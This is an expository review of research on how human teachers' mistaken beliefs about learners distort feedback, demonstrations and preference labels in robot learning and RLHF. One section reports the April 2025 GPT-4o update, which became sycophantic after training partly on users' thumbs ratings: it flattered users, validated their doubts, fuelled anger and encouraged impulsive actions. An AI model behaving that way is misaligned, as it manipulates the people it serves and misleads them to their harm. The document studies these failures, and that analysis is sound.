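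What a learner can infer from silence depends on the trainer's habits. In an invented example, one trainer praises 80% of correct actions and scolds 10% of wrong ones, so she is silent after 20% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones. If the learner starts with even odds that an action was correct, her silence lowers the probability to 18%. Another trainer praises 10% of correct actions and scolds 80% of wrong ones, so her silence raises the probability to 82%.

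A learner can estimate such habits as it goes, but they change. MacGlashan and colleagues note that this approach assumes feedback doesn't depend on how well the learner is doing. A trainer might praise a dog generously until it has learned the route, then stop because it no longer needs encouragement. A learner that has worked out that she praises correct actions will take her silence as a sign that it is making mistakes.

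Silence from the same kind of person can also mean opposite things. Some participants in the study by Hilpert and colleagues would have stepped back because the robot seemed to have mastered the task. Another would have done so out of helplessness: "I have reached the end of my wisdom".

### What onlookers miss

A teacher who judges a learner against its own record needs to know how well the learner is doing. In Ho and colleagues' experiment with the scripted dog, people's daily ratings of the dog's ability followed its real ability almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.95. Their ratings of its improvement from one day to the next were much less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.44, even though the dog walked on only nine tiles and its path made its ability plain.

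Real reinforcement learners are harder to judge. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, looked for misunderstandings in 816 written observations about how robots learn, along with the 204 teaching answers from the study of 34 people. They found three kinds:

- People took exploration for aimlessness. One wrote that "the robot is not learning here at all".
- They overlooked gradual improvement or expected it sooner, and put a success down to "an accidental movement".
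- They thought the robot had its priorities wrong, for example that it cared about avoiding furniture above all else.

The cleaning robot in these videos makes the second mistake easy to understand. In a simulated version of the task, each update moved one of the robot's Q-learning scores a tenth of the way towards its new estimate, with γ = 0.95. Suppose all the scores start at 0 and the exit is worth 1. When the robot first reaches the exit, the score for its last move rises to 0.1, but the exit doesn't yet affect the scores for earlier moves. If the robot takes the same route again, the score for the second-to-last move rises to 0.0095. The exit doesn't affect the score for a move 14 steps away until the fourteenth visit. Meanwhile, the robot may wander exactly as before, even though information about the exit is spreading back through the scores for earlier moves.

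A teacher who sees only the wandering may tell the robot to try something else just as it is making progress. These participants only watched, so the studies don't show how the misunderstanding would affect their teaching. The videos also made gradual progress hard to see. One video compressed 10,000 practice runs into 94 seconds, using policies saved every 500 runs. *Grounding Insight* gives examples of each misunderstanding but no counts, so it is unclear how common they are.

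As a remedy, Hilpert and colleagues propose displaying the changes in the scores. Their "Insight" signal averages, over the last five steps, the size of the gap between the robot's score for an action and its new estimate after seeing the result. They present it as the robot's equivalent of an "Aha!" moment. In simulation, the signal peaked during the first 2,400 steps, before the robot was visibly collecting more reward, and continued in weakening waves after performance levelled off.

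They have not yet shown it to any teachers, and it may mislead them because, strictly speaking, it measures surprise. The readings were highest when the robot broke a vase, which it did too rarely for the surprise to wear off. A teacher who took a high reading to mean progress would think the robot was making the most progress when it broke a vase.

### A thumbs-up to a chatbot

Chat assistants collect the same kind of feedback from far more people, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under most replies. Companies train these systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means fitting a reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers and then training the model to score well on it. Ratings from ordinary users can become another part of that reward.

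OpenAI described the results of trying this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update had added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Before the release, results from automated evaluations and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update.

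This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, and the company changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Unlike the problem in the dog experiments, this one can arise without a loop. A user who likes being agreed with may sincerely give a thumbs-up because an answer pleased her, but she is probably not asking for a model that agrees with everybody. Training on many such ratings turns judgments of single answers into a general instruction that none of the users gave.

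The effect of users' feedback depends on how they give it. If a user types "shorter, please", her words become part of the conversation and affect later replies. An assistant with a memory feature may also save a note that she likes short answers and add it to the text the model receives in later conversations, but this doesn't change the model itself. A thumbs-down doesn't affect the next reply. The company may pool it with other people's ratings to train a later version and, depending on her settings, may use the conversation too.

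It is hard to find studies from 2025 or 2026 that ask users directly whether they expect a thumbs-down to change the next answer, their own future conversations or the answers other people get, though such studies would not be difficult to run. Without that evidence, one can only describe the harm that mistaken expectations would do. A user who expects a thumbs-down to correct the assistant immediately may press it instead of explaining what was wrong. A user who assumes that ratings have no effect may give them carelessly, or only when delighted or furious, and the company will train on them as if they were considered judgements.

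Memory makes it harder for a user to tell whether her feedback retrained the model. If she complains about long answers and the assistant gives short ones a week later, she has good reason to think it learned from her. The assistant may only have saved a note, which she can delete, but to her this would look the same as retraining.

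## Demonstrations and examples chosen for the wrong learner

Unlike a thumbs-down, a demonstration or a labelled example gives the learner the right answer, but it is harder for the teacher to choose, because she must pick a few cases to represent all those the learner will meet. To pick well, she has to imagine what the learner already knows, which features of a case it uses, and how far it will *generalise*, or extend what it has learned from one case to others. She then chooses examples to teach what she thinks it is missing. If any of her beliefs about the learner is false, her examples may suit a different learner better.

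### What the teacher takes for granted

A teacher leaves out whatever she assumes the learner already knows. Ramaraj (2021), in *Robots that Help Humans Build Better Mental Models of Robots*, imagines an instructor teaching a robot to build a tower from coloured blocks. She says, correctly, that a blue block is on a green block, and the robot answers "I don't see it". It has learned the terms "small block" and "medium block" but no colours. She didn't teach it colours because she assumed it knew them, and she can't tell from its answer that this is the problem, since a faulty camera could also explain it. A teacher who underestimated what the robot knew would waste examples on things it had already learned.

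A teacher's belief about which features the learner uses determines which cases she thinks are hard. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, asked people to teach a program to tell photographs of polar bears from those of other animals. The instructions explained that the program analysed the colours in each picture. Some participants were also advised to show animals that were easy to confuse with polar bears, and they often chose a particular picture of a panda. Pandas look like polar bears to people, but the colours in this picture were not at all close to those in the polar bear pictures. The program was more likely to confuse polar bears with a wolf or a seal in the snow. The advised participants also chose more animals in snow, so they had partly understood how the program worked, but they still used some of their examples on a likeness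 it could not detect. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, in *Show or Tell?* (2020), report that demonstrations are more robust than explanations when teacher and learner perceive different things, so demonstrations may be the safer choice in cases like this.

A teacher's beliefs about how a robot generalises affect when she stops giving demonstrations. Suppose a nursery worker shows a robot how to remove three dead plants from the front row of a tray. If she wrongly expects it to manage the back row too, she stops too early. If she thinks it needs a demonstration for every position when one per row would do, she gives unnecessary demonstrations. The robot might also generalise further than she expects and remove healthy plants, because she didn't think to show it a plant to leave alone.

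### Scoring the teacher

Researchers usually measure how well a robot has learned, and much less often how well someone has taught it. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, proposed two scores for the teacher:

efficacy = situations in the task that the robot can now handle ÷ all situations in the task

efficiency = efficacy ÷ number of demonstrations

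If a tray has 100 plants and the robot can remove 80 of them after four demonstrations, efficacy is 0.8 and efficiency is 0.2. A fifth demonstration that adds nothing lowers efficiency to 0.16.

Sena and Howard also defined three ways in which teaching fails. *Undemonstrated states* are situations the robot still can't handle when the teacher thinks she has finished, which means she overestimated what it had learned. An *ambiguous demonstration* adds little or nothing, typically because it closely resembles an earlier one. They attribute these to the teacher underestimating how much each demonstration has already achieved. An *incorrect demonstration* fails to show the task, as when someone tries to pick one plant but picks its neighbour. The cause is usually a slip or a lack of skill with the robot.

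In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning guided a small robot arm by hand through a flat maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, and the researchers tested it from 140 points. Each person taught it once without feedback, once with a picture after each demonstration that showed the robot's successful paths in green and its failures in red, and once with the picture plus rules about where to demonstrate next. Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the picture, and 14% with the picture and rules. The first gain is an increase of 76%, though Sena and Howard describe it as an improvement of about 180%, apparently because 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6.

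Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven of the 30 did reasonably well. With the picture, everyone came close to full coverage. The rules made no clear difference once people could see what the robot had learned. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since each person taught under all three conditions, apparently in the same order.

Few real tasks can be shown in one picture, so the second experiment used a full-sized arm and a tray of 100 plants. The 36 participants worked at a horticultural site and knew how to sort plants. Each taught the robot in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. They were divided into four groups. The first group did not see the robot perform until the end of a session. For the second, the robot repeated each demonstration immediately. For the third, it attempted the same five plants after every demonstration, one in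 each corner of the tray and one in the centre. The fourth group chose when and where to test it.

| Feedback during teaching | Mean efficiency | Wrong plant demonstrated | Undemonstrated states | Ambiguous demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 4 | 499 | 54 |
| Repeat of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 0 | 619 | 51 |
| Five fixed tests | 23.5% | 3 | 827 | 6 |
| Tests chosen by the teacher | 15.3% | 3 | 485 | 39 |

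Seeing the robot repeat a demonstration helped people avoid picking the wrong plant but gave them no information about other positions, so they kept giving redundant demonstrations. Teachers who chose their own tests did little better than those with no feedback. They could have tested the four corners and the centre themselves, but novices apparently don't know to do so, and their experience with plants didn't make up for not knowing how the robot generalised.

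The five fixed tests almost eliminated redundant demonstrations, and Sena and Howard regard this group's teaching as the best. But the group also left the most plants that the robot could not handle, 827 of the 2,700 in its 27 sessions. That is about 31%, compared with 18% for the group without feedback. The efficiency score partly hides this difference, because a single demonstration that lets the robot handle 30 plants scores 0.30, while five that let it handle all 100 score 0.20. The teachers may have stopped too soon or run out of time, since five tests at about 25 seconds each took about two minutes after every demonstration. On this evidence, good feedback made each demonstration more effective but did not produce a more capable robot within 15 minutes.

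### Obvious cases first

The mathematical theory of teaching concerns the smallest number of examples that will leave a learner with only one rule that fits them all. For a rule that divides a line at a single point, that number is two, with one example just to each side of the boundary. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) tested whether people teach this way.

In one study, 31 people arranged photographs of objects along a ruler by how easily someone could pick them up with one hand, and labeled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". A toothbrush marked one end and a building the other. The participants then taught the idea to a humanlike robot by holding up cards and saying whether each object was graspable, using as few cards as they felt necessary. They didn't know that the robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing.

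Nobody started at the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable and six with the least graspable. Fourteen people started with clear cases of both kinds and then tended to work towards the boundary, fourteen went along the line from one side to the other, and three showed only graspable objects. The average lesson took about eight cards. When the researchers asked why they had not started near the boundary, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

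Starting with clear examples makes sense if the learner might be attending to the wrong feature. Khan and colleagues consider a learner that picks at random among all the single-feature rules that fit the cards so far. Graspability runs from 0 to 1, with the true boundary at ½. If the teacher shows one graspable object with rating a and one ungraspable object with rating b, the learner's expected error on new objects is:

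error = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] ÷ [2 × (a − b + c)]

Here c is the total distance between the two objects on the irrelevant features, such as colour or age. The distance averages a third of a point per feature, so c is about 3 when there are nine irrelevant features.

| | The learner considers only graspability | The learner considers nine other features too |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards next to the boundary | close to 0% | 50% |
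| Two cards from the ends | 25% | 44% |

Very few rules about graspability fit two cards at the boundary. If the learner also considers other features, nearly all the rules that still fit are about those features, and they are right only half the time. Two cards from the ends leave many possible rules about graspability, and even one with a badly placed boundary is more accurate than a rule about an irrelevant feature. As the lesson goes on, the cards quickly eliminate rules about irrelevant features. After eight cards, four of each kind, an irrelevant feature has only a one in 35 chance of still separating them correctly. Cards closer to the boundary are then more useful.

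This account fits people's choices but doesn't establish why they made them. Khan and colleagues developed it to explain the results, present it as a possible rationale, and did not measure which features the teachers thought the robot was using. It also doesn't explain the left-to-right lessons. Still, it suggests that a teaching sequence that is inefficient for a learner that uses one feature can be sensible for the learner the teacher has in mind.

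### Telling people what to show

If people teach badly because they have the wrong learner in mind, one remedy is to give them instructions that suit the actual learner. Cakmak and Thomaz tried this in four online experiments. In the first, 160 people taught a program to recognise types of cartoon face. In one version, the faces had 16 features with two settings each, and an angry face was any with slanted brows and a downturned mouth. Participants knew the definition, and the screen highlighted the features that mattered, so any trouble came from teaching the program rather than from uncertainty about the goal.

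Four faces are enough to teach this rule:

1. Show an angry face.
2. Show another angry face with all 14 irrelevant features reversed.
3. Change only the brows, and show the result as not angry.
4. Restore the brows, change only the mouth, and show that as not angry.

The second face rules out 14 irrelevant features at once. Many people instead changed these features one at a time, which would take 14 faces to rule them all out. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people treated the program as if it learned like a human. A person might well miss the point if 14 things changed together, but the program compared every feature.

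Half the participants received step-by-step instructions like these. Of the 80 who did not, 17 eventually gave the program enough examples to identify the rule, and only one did so with the fewest possible. Of the 80 who received instructions, 41 succeeded, 17 of them with the fewest possible. After the minimum number of examples, the program's accuracy averaged 39% for participants without instructions and 82% for those with them.

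Many people still struggled when given instructions. Only 17 followed them perfectly, yet 57 said they had no problems, so at least 40 made mistakes without reporting any difficulty. Those who reported trouble found the later steps hard, mainly because they had to restore the original face each time and remember what they had already changed. A better understanding of the learner would not prevent these failures of memory and attention.

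The other experiments gave people looser advice, which was to vary the positive examples and choose negative ones that nearly qualify. With the faces, this worked better than no advice but not as well as the steps, partly because people didn't know how many examples to give. With the animal photographs, the program learned faster from people who had the advice, but both groups ended with nearly perfect results because there were only 50 pictures. When people taught a program to recognise the Greek letter alpha, drawn with a mouse, those who had the advice spent less time teaching and ended with more accurate programs.

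These experiments do not show that people came to understand the learner better. The instructions told them what to show, and someone can follow such a procedure without knowing why it works. Cakmak and Thomaz thought explaining the program itself would be inefficient, since a teacher would have to understand the explanation and then work out the best examples from it. But a procedure suits only one kind of learner, and users may not realise they need a new one when the maker changes the learning method, as Nest did.

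### Good examples for a narrower learner

Teachers can give bad examples because they choose poorly or because they have a wrong model of the learner, and in most teaching tasks it is hard to tell which. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) designed an experiment to separate the two causes, with people as both teachers and learners. Twenty teachers learned that a machine switched on whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it, whatever else was there. Each then chose three to 20 combinations of the machine's five blocks to teach the rule to somebody who knew nothing about the machine. Ten new people learned from each teacher's examples and predicted whether each of the 31 possible combinations would switch the machine on.

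The teachers gave an average of 8.2 examples, well above the minimum, and rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7. Only half of the 200 learners got at least 30 of the 31 predictions right. When the researchers asked how the machine worked, 42 learners understood that it needed certain blocks but named the wrong ones. Another 45 gave the wrong kind of explanation, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the letters had to spell an English word.

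Aboody and colleagues then gave the same examples to a computer model of a learner and varied the rules it could consider. In the simplest version, the model considered 30 rules, each involving one block or two blocks joined by "and" or "or". The examples from 15 of the 20 teachers were enough for it to identify the right rule with more than 95% certainty. When the researchers allowed more complicated rules, such as "B, together with either E or C", bringing the total to 120, only five teachers' examples were enough. Most teachers had therefore chosen well for a learner who considered only simple rules about blocks, but real learners considered far more.

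In a second study, 200 new learners first saw two other machines that were switched on by one or more blocks. This steered them away from ideas about distance and spelling, and they did better with the same examples. The improvement supports the view that the teachers' main mistake was about what learners would consider, but only indirectly, because nobody measured what the teachers believed. Some teachers may have realised that a learner might think of English words and decided that this was too unlikely to address, although the teachers' high confidence suggests that most did not see the danger. Five teachers also made mistakes in choosing, because their examples were insufficient even for the simplest learner.

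The maze experiment also suggests that the teacher's model of the learner matters, because people taught better once they could see what the robot had learned, and rules for choosing the next demonstration added no clear benefit. But teachers don't all go wrong in the same direction. Khan and colleagues suppose that teachers imagine a learner who considers many irrelevant features, whereas the teachers in the block experiment apparently imagined one who considered too few. The effect of such a mismatch depends on the machine. A program that can represent only simple rules about blocks would have learned from most of those 20 teachers, while one that also used the distances between blocks could have made the same mistake as the human learners.

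People also seem to have preferences that a model of the learner doesn't explain. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025), participants taught short patterns by making necklaces, which can be written as strings of 0s and 1s. To teach 00, 100 and 101, they were more likely to make 0010010100, whereas a model of an ideal teacher favoured the more complex 1000000101. Adding a penalty for complexity to the model did not fully account for the difference. Yet the ideal-teacher model still predicted people's choices better than one that favoured simple examples regardless of the learner, so people do appear to consider the learner when choosing examples.

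### Teaching and testing

In most of these experiments, people could convey a rule only by giving examples. Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), in *Unpacking Human Teachers’ Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, let ten people teach more freely, over video calls, with a researcher openly playing the part of the robot. The task was to teach it to build walls from coloured blocks in a simulated world. The participants gave 493 instructions, and the researchers inferred five intentions behind them:

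- **Inform:** introduce a concept, for example with "All these objects are cylinders."
- **Expand:** add to a concept. One teacher scattered the blocks of a blue wall and said, "This is not a blue wall."
- **Evaluate:** find out what the robot knows, by asking a question or having it build something.
- **Correct:** fill a gap that a failure has revealed.
- **Revise:** rephrase or withdraw an instruction.

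Teachers use examples for different purposes. A teacher who suspects that the robot will generalise the concept of a wall too far can show it scattered blocks to mark the concept's limits. Asking the robot "Is this a wall?" gives it no new example, but lets the teacher check her beliefs about the learner before choosing the next one.

People combined these moves in very different ways. One finished the task in 46 turns and another needed 223. One started with colours and shapes, tested the robot on them and worked up to walls, while another began by building a whole wall and describing each step. With ten people and one simple task, the study can't show how common each style is. The robot's replies also came from a script.

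The script also shows how little a test can reveal. After giving the robot some examples, one participant asked it to build a wall, and it replied, "I cannot do that." When the participant asked why, it gave the same answer. Ramaraj and colleagues suggest that a robot's reply should help the teacher find the missing concept. Here, the participant had to guess whether the robot lacked the idea of a wall, the steps for building one or the meaning of a word in the request, and each gap would have needed a different next example.

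## Preferences and corrections given under false beliefs

Choosing between two plans a machine proposes, or correcting one, is easier for a teacher than demonstrating the task, because she doesn't have to produce good behaviour herself. But she still has to predict what will happen when the machine carries out a plan, since that determines how good the plan is. She may predict wrongly because she misunderstands the world or misjudges how well the machine will perform.

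### From choices to a reward function

RLHF fits a reward function to people's choices between two chatbot answers or two short clips of behaviour. A program looks for the function that makes a person's choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this quantity:

loss = −(sum over all comparisons of log P(the option she chose | reward function))

Suppose a person chooses between two clips, and a candidate reward function scores her choice two points above the other clip. The usual formula then gives her choice a probability of 88%, which adds 0.13 to the loss. If a candidate scores her choice two points below the other clip, the probability is 12%, which adds 2.13. The program adjusts the reward function over thousands of such comparisons.

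Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats inconsistent answers as random slips that average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't average out. In two RLHF datasets, the inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

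### Outcomes or decisions

To calculate the probability of a choice, a designer has to decide what people are comparing. Most RLHF research assumes that they compare the *partial return* of each clip, which is the total reward collected within it:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(return of A − return of B))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare *regret* instead, meaning how far the behaviour in each clip fell short of the best possible:

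regret of a clip = V\*(start) − [return of the clip + V\*(end)]

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(regret of B − regret of A))

V\* is the total reward an agent would earn by acting perfectly from a given position onwards. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1, so V\*(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away.

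| | Return of the clip | V\*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, because the score falls by two points in both. The regret model predicts that they will choose the first about 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues also describe one clip that stops just before a car hits a wall and another in which the car escapes with a scrape. The crash happens after the first clip ends, so only the scrape lowers the score, and the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash.

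The partial return model therefore assumes that a person judges only what happened on the screen, while the regret model assumes that she judges the decisions, including where they were leading. The formula above applies when chance plays no part. When it does, Knox and colleagues compare the value of each action with that of the best one available, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

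Partial return can also leave it undetermined whether the robot should reach its goal. If all the clips have the same length, adding two points to every step raises both totals equally and doesn't change any predicted choice. A reward of −1 per step, which makes the robot hurry to its goal, therefore fits the comparisons exactly as well as +1 per step, which makes it stay away forever.

Knox and colleagues tested the partial return and regret models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who had learned how a delivery van earned and lost money and then compared clips of it driving. The partial return model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 54% (an average loss of 0.62) and the regret model 57% (a loss of 0.57), compared with 50% (a loss of 0.69) for random guessing. The regret model did better, but neither predicted individual choices well.

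Regret also requires more of the person, who must know how the world will respond to decisions in order to recognise good ones. Knox and colleagues violated this assumption to some extent by making the best route hard to work out, but they had taught everyone the rules of the task, so they did not test what happens when people have the rules wrong.

### Ice, grass and an elf

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this by changing what people believed about the ground while keeping the goal the same. Their 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped plan routes for an elf who had to cross a grid to fetch a cookie without falling into holes. The maps showed either dry grass or ice. A random half then read that the ground was stable and its edges completely safe. The others read that it was extremely slippery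 and sloped towards the cliffs.

Participants next rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave three kinds of feedback, in random order:

- **Comparison:** choose the better of two routes.
- **Correction:** drag points on a proposed route to change it.
- **Intervention:** place up to five obstacles, each of which stops Elfie's plan at that point and makes her plan again from there.

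The researchers scored the resulting routes by how closely they resembled the best ones for slippery or stable ground. They calculated the best routes using a penalty of 1 for each step, a penalty of 100 for a fall and a reward of 10 for the cookie. In the slippery version, Elfie had a one in three chance of slipping towards the hole from any tile beside it. Each such tile therefore carries an average penalty of about 33 points, so a detour of several steps is worth taking. On stable ground, the same detour loses a point per extra step with no benefit.

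Shaheen and colleagues used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, to test whether beliefs explained the change in feedback. On the grassy maps, the safe instruction lowered ratings of slipperiness by 1.326 standard deviations compared with the danger instruction. Among people who read the same instruction, a difference of one standard deviation in the rating went with a difference of 0.448 standard deviations in feedback scores. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect, the part of the instruction's influence that seems to have worked by changing people's beliefs.

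| | Stable-looking grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe instruction on perceived slipperiness | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback per unit of perceived slipperiness | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect, through belief | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect, by any other route | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The negative effects mean that the safe instruction moved people's feedback towards short routes beside the holes. Neither interval includes zero. The indirect effect looks larger on grass, but the difference could easily be due to chance. There was also no clear difference between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not solve the problem. But with only about 100 people for each type of ground, the study could have missed a modest difference.

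The instructions also had a direct effect in both settings, separate from their effect through the measured belief. Adding the two effects together suggests that the measured belief accounted for about 56% of the total on grass and 33% on ice. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the instructions described the ground and didn't recommend a route. A single question with five possible answers may also have missed part of what people believed.

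The evidence is strongest that the instructions changed the feedback, because people were randomly assigned to read one version or another. The evidence on the role of belief is weaker, because the researchers measured belief after the instructions and did not randomise it. Someone who read the warning carefully might give both a higher rating and more cautious routes, even if the first didn't cause the second. The analysis adjusts for people's earlier ratings and a route they drew before the instructions, but it can't adjust for how seriously they took the warning.

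Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. Shaheen and colleagues chose this design to keep participants' beliefs from changing during the experiment, so the study can't show whether watching Elfie would correct a false belief. They doubt that it always would, because a cautious user may keep steering the agent away from the action that would disprove the belief. The instructions were also far more explicit than most of what people learn about their surroundings.

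### How a belief becomes a reward

Shaheen and colleagues did not train a learner on the feedback they collected, but the likely error is the one in the example of the driver on ice. A learner that assumes the user knows the ground is stable will interpret her detours as a dislike of the tiles beside the holes, and will avoid those tiles even when that means she loses something she cares about.

When a person acts on a false belief, the error in the reward inferred from their behaviour depends on how much the belief changes that behaviour. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* showed in simulation that standard methods fail to recover the reward when demonstrators are wrong about how their actions affect the environment. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) varied the size of the mistake, using simulated people who underestimated the chance of an unintended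 move. The error in the inferred reward grew faster in some environments than in others, and the change in the demonstrators' behaviour predicted this error better than the size of the false belief did. If someone badly misjudges how slippery a patch of ice is but would take the same route anyway, the mistake does not affect the inference.

Switching from partial return to regret does not remove the problem. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly. She wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. She therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left, away from the treasure. A learner that uses the regret model and knows the grid has solid edges will conclude that something valuable is on the left.

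They propose scoring each clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

score of a clip = return of the clip + V(end)

V(end) is the future reward the user expects from the clip's last position, whether or not she is right. The learner estimates the reward function and V together, then acts on the reward function alone. In this example, V accounts for the user's odd belief about the left edge, so the belief doesn't distort the learner's estimate of her goal.

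Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. Their method recovered the same reward function from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. It learned faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same place, because V then cancels out. The simulated users chose exactly as the model assumes, so the result shows what the method can do in principle, but not how well it would work with real people.

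A person's belief about the future can mislead a learner even when the belief is correct, if the learner assumes partial return, meaning that people judge an option only by the reward within it and not by what follows. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

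Their mathematical example shows how much damage this can do. To give it illustrative numbers, suppose a goal is worth 20 points, the only way to reach it is through an unpleasant state that loses 1 point per step, and the learner must then wait about 100 steps before trying again. Each cycle earns 19 points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the unpleasant state +1 because people liked where it led. In learned reward, the cycle earns about 0.21 a step, but staying in the unpleasant state forever earns 1 a step. The learner therefore stays there, and the user loses a point at every step.

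### A road along a cliff

A person can also know the world perfectly and be wrong about how well the learner will act in it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with two routes to its destination. One runs straight along the edge of a cliff, and the other is longer but stays well away from the edge. The cliff road is better for a car that never makes a mistake.

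Suppose the cliff road saves time worth 20 points and going over the edge loses 200. The cliff road is better only if the chance of a fall is below 10%. A rater who thinks the chance is 2% expects an average gain of 16 points and chooses the cliff road. If the trained car actually goes over 20% of the time, her choice loses an average of 20 points.

A rater who assumes that a learner is perfect can make it dangerous. The fastest behaviour often leaves no margin for error, and she sees no reason to want one, so her approval teaches the car to drive where its mistakes do the most harm. She can influence which road it takes, but she can't steer for it once it is there. Conversely, a rater who thinks a competent car is clumsy will teach it to take the long road unnecessarily.

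To describe such choices, Dandekar and colleagues propose a *belief-based* preference model:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β(S of A − S of B))

As before, β measures how reliably the person chooses the option she values more. For each clip, S adds up the advantages of its actions, with later actions discounted by γ. These advantages are measured against the policy the person imagines the learner will follow after training, whereas COACH measures them against the learner's current policy. If she imagines a perfect policy, the belief-based model becomes the regret model, with discounting and β added.

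Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs for a rater as those that would lead her to give the most useful labels, meaning the labels that produce the best learner obtainable from the pairs in front of her. She should assume the learner will behave perfectly if it is capable of doing so and the comparisons are unlimited and error-free, but she should usually assume less if the learner is limited.

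Their main theorem limits the harm when her beliefs differ from this ideal. Let δ be the size of her error about the value of one action in one situation:

return with her belief ≥ return with the ideal belief − δ ÷ (1 − γ)

If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the trained learner loses at most 20 points. It loses nothing if the error is too small to change which option the rater prefers. The proof requires clips of a single action, a rater who always chooses the action she believes is better, and a learner that stores a separate choice for each situation and follows every preference. Dandekar and colleagues also derive a bound for less consistent raters, and another that gives less weight to errors about situations the learner rarely reaches. The bounds don't cover neural networks, in which a preference about one situation can change behaviour in others.

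The simulations of a learner that can't perform perfectly used a seven-by-seven grid with one goal and two cliff squares. The learner acted at random a fixed proportion of the time, and simulated raters compared 100 routes under various beliefs about that proportion. The table gives the average return after training.

| Rater's belief | Learner never random | Random 10% of the time | Random 30% | Random 50% |
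|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| Random 10% of the time | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| Random 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| Random 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result for three of the four learners. The exception was the learner that acted randomly 10% of the time, for which assuming perfection worked better. Assuming that the clumsiest learner was perfect lowered the score by about one point compared with an accurate belief, while underestimating the perfect learner lowered it by more than four. Unnecessary caution was therefore the worse mistake in this grid. On a real cliff road, which mistake is worse would depend on how bad a fall is.

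### Does a crash change what people prefer?

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs about a learner affect their choices. They asked participants to help improve a simulated self-driving car by comparing 15 pairs of videos. In each pair, one car drove faster, for example by overtaking, and the other drove more cautiously, but both drove legally. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video.

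Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and data-quality checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of these to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash chose more cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call small. If one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash will be the more cautious about two times in three, counting ties as half.

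The group that saw neither video did not differ clearly from either of the others, so it is unclear whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them bolder, or both. The size of the effect among ordinary raters is also uncertain, because the analysis excluded so many people and all the less confident answers. Nobody trained a car on these preferences, so only the theory and the simulations support the link from beliefs to unsafe driving.

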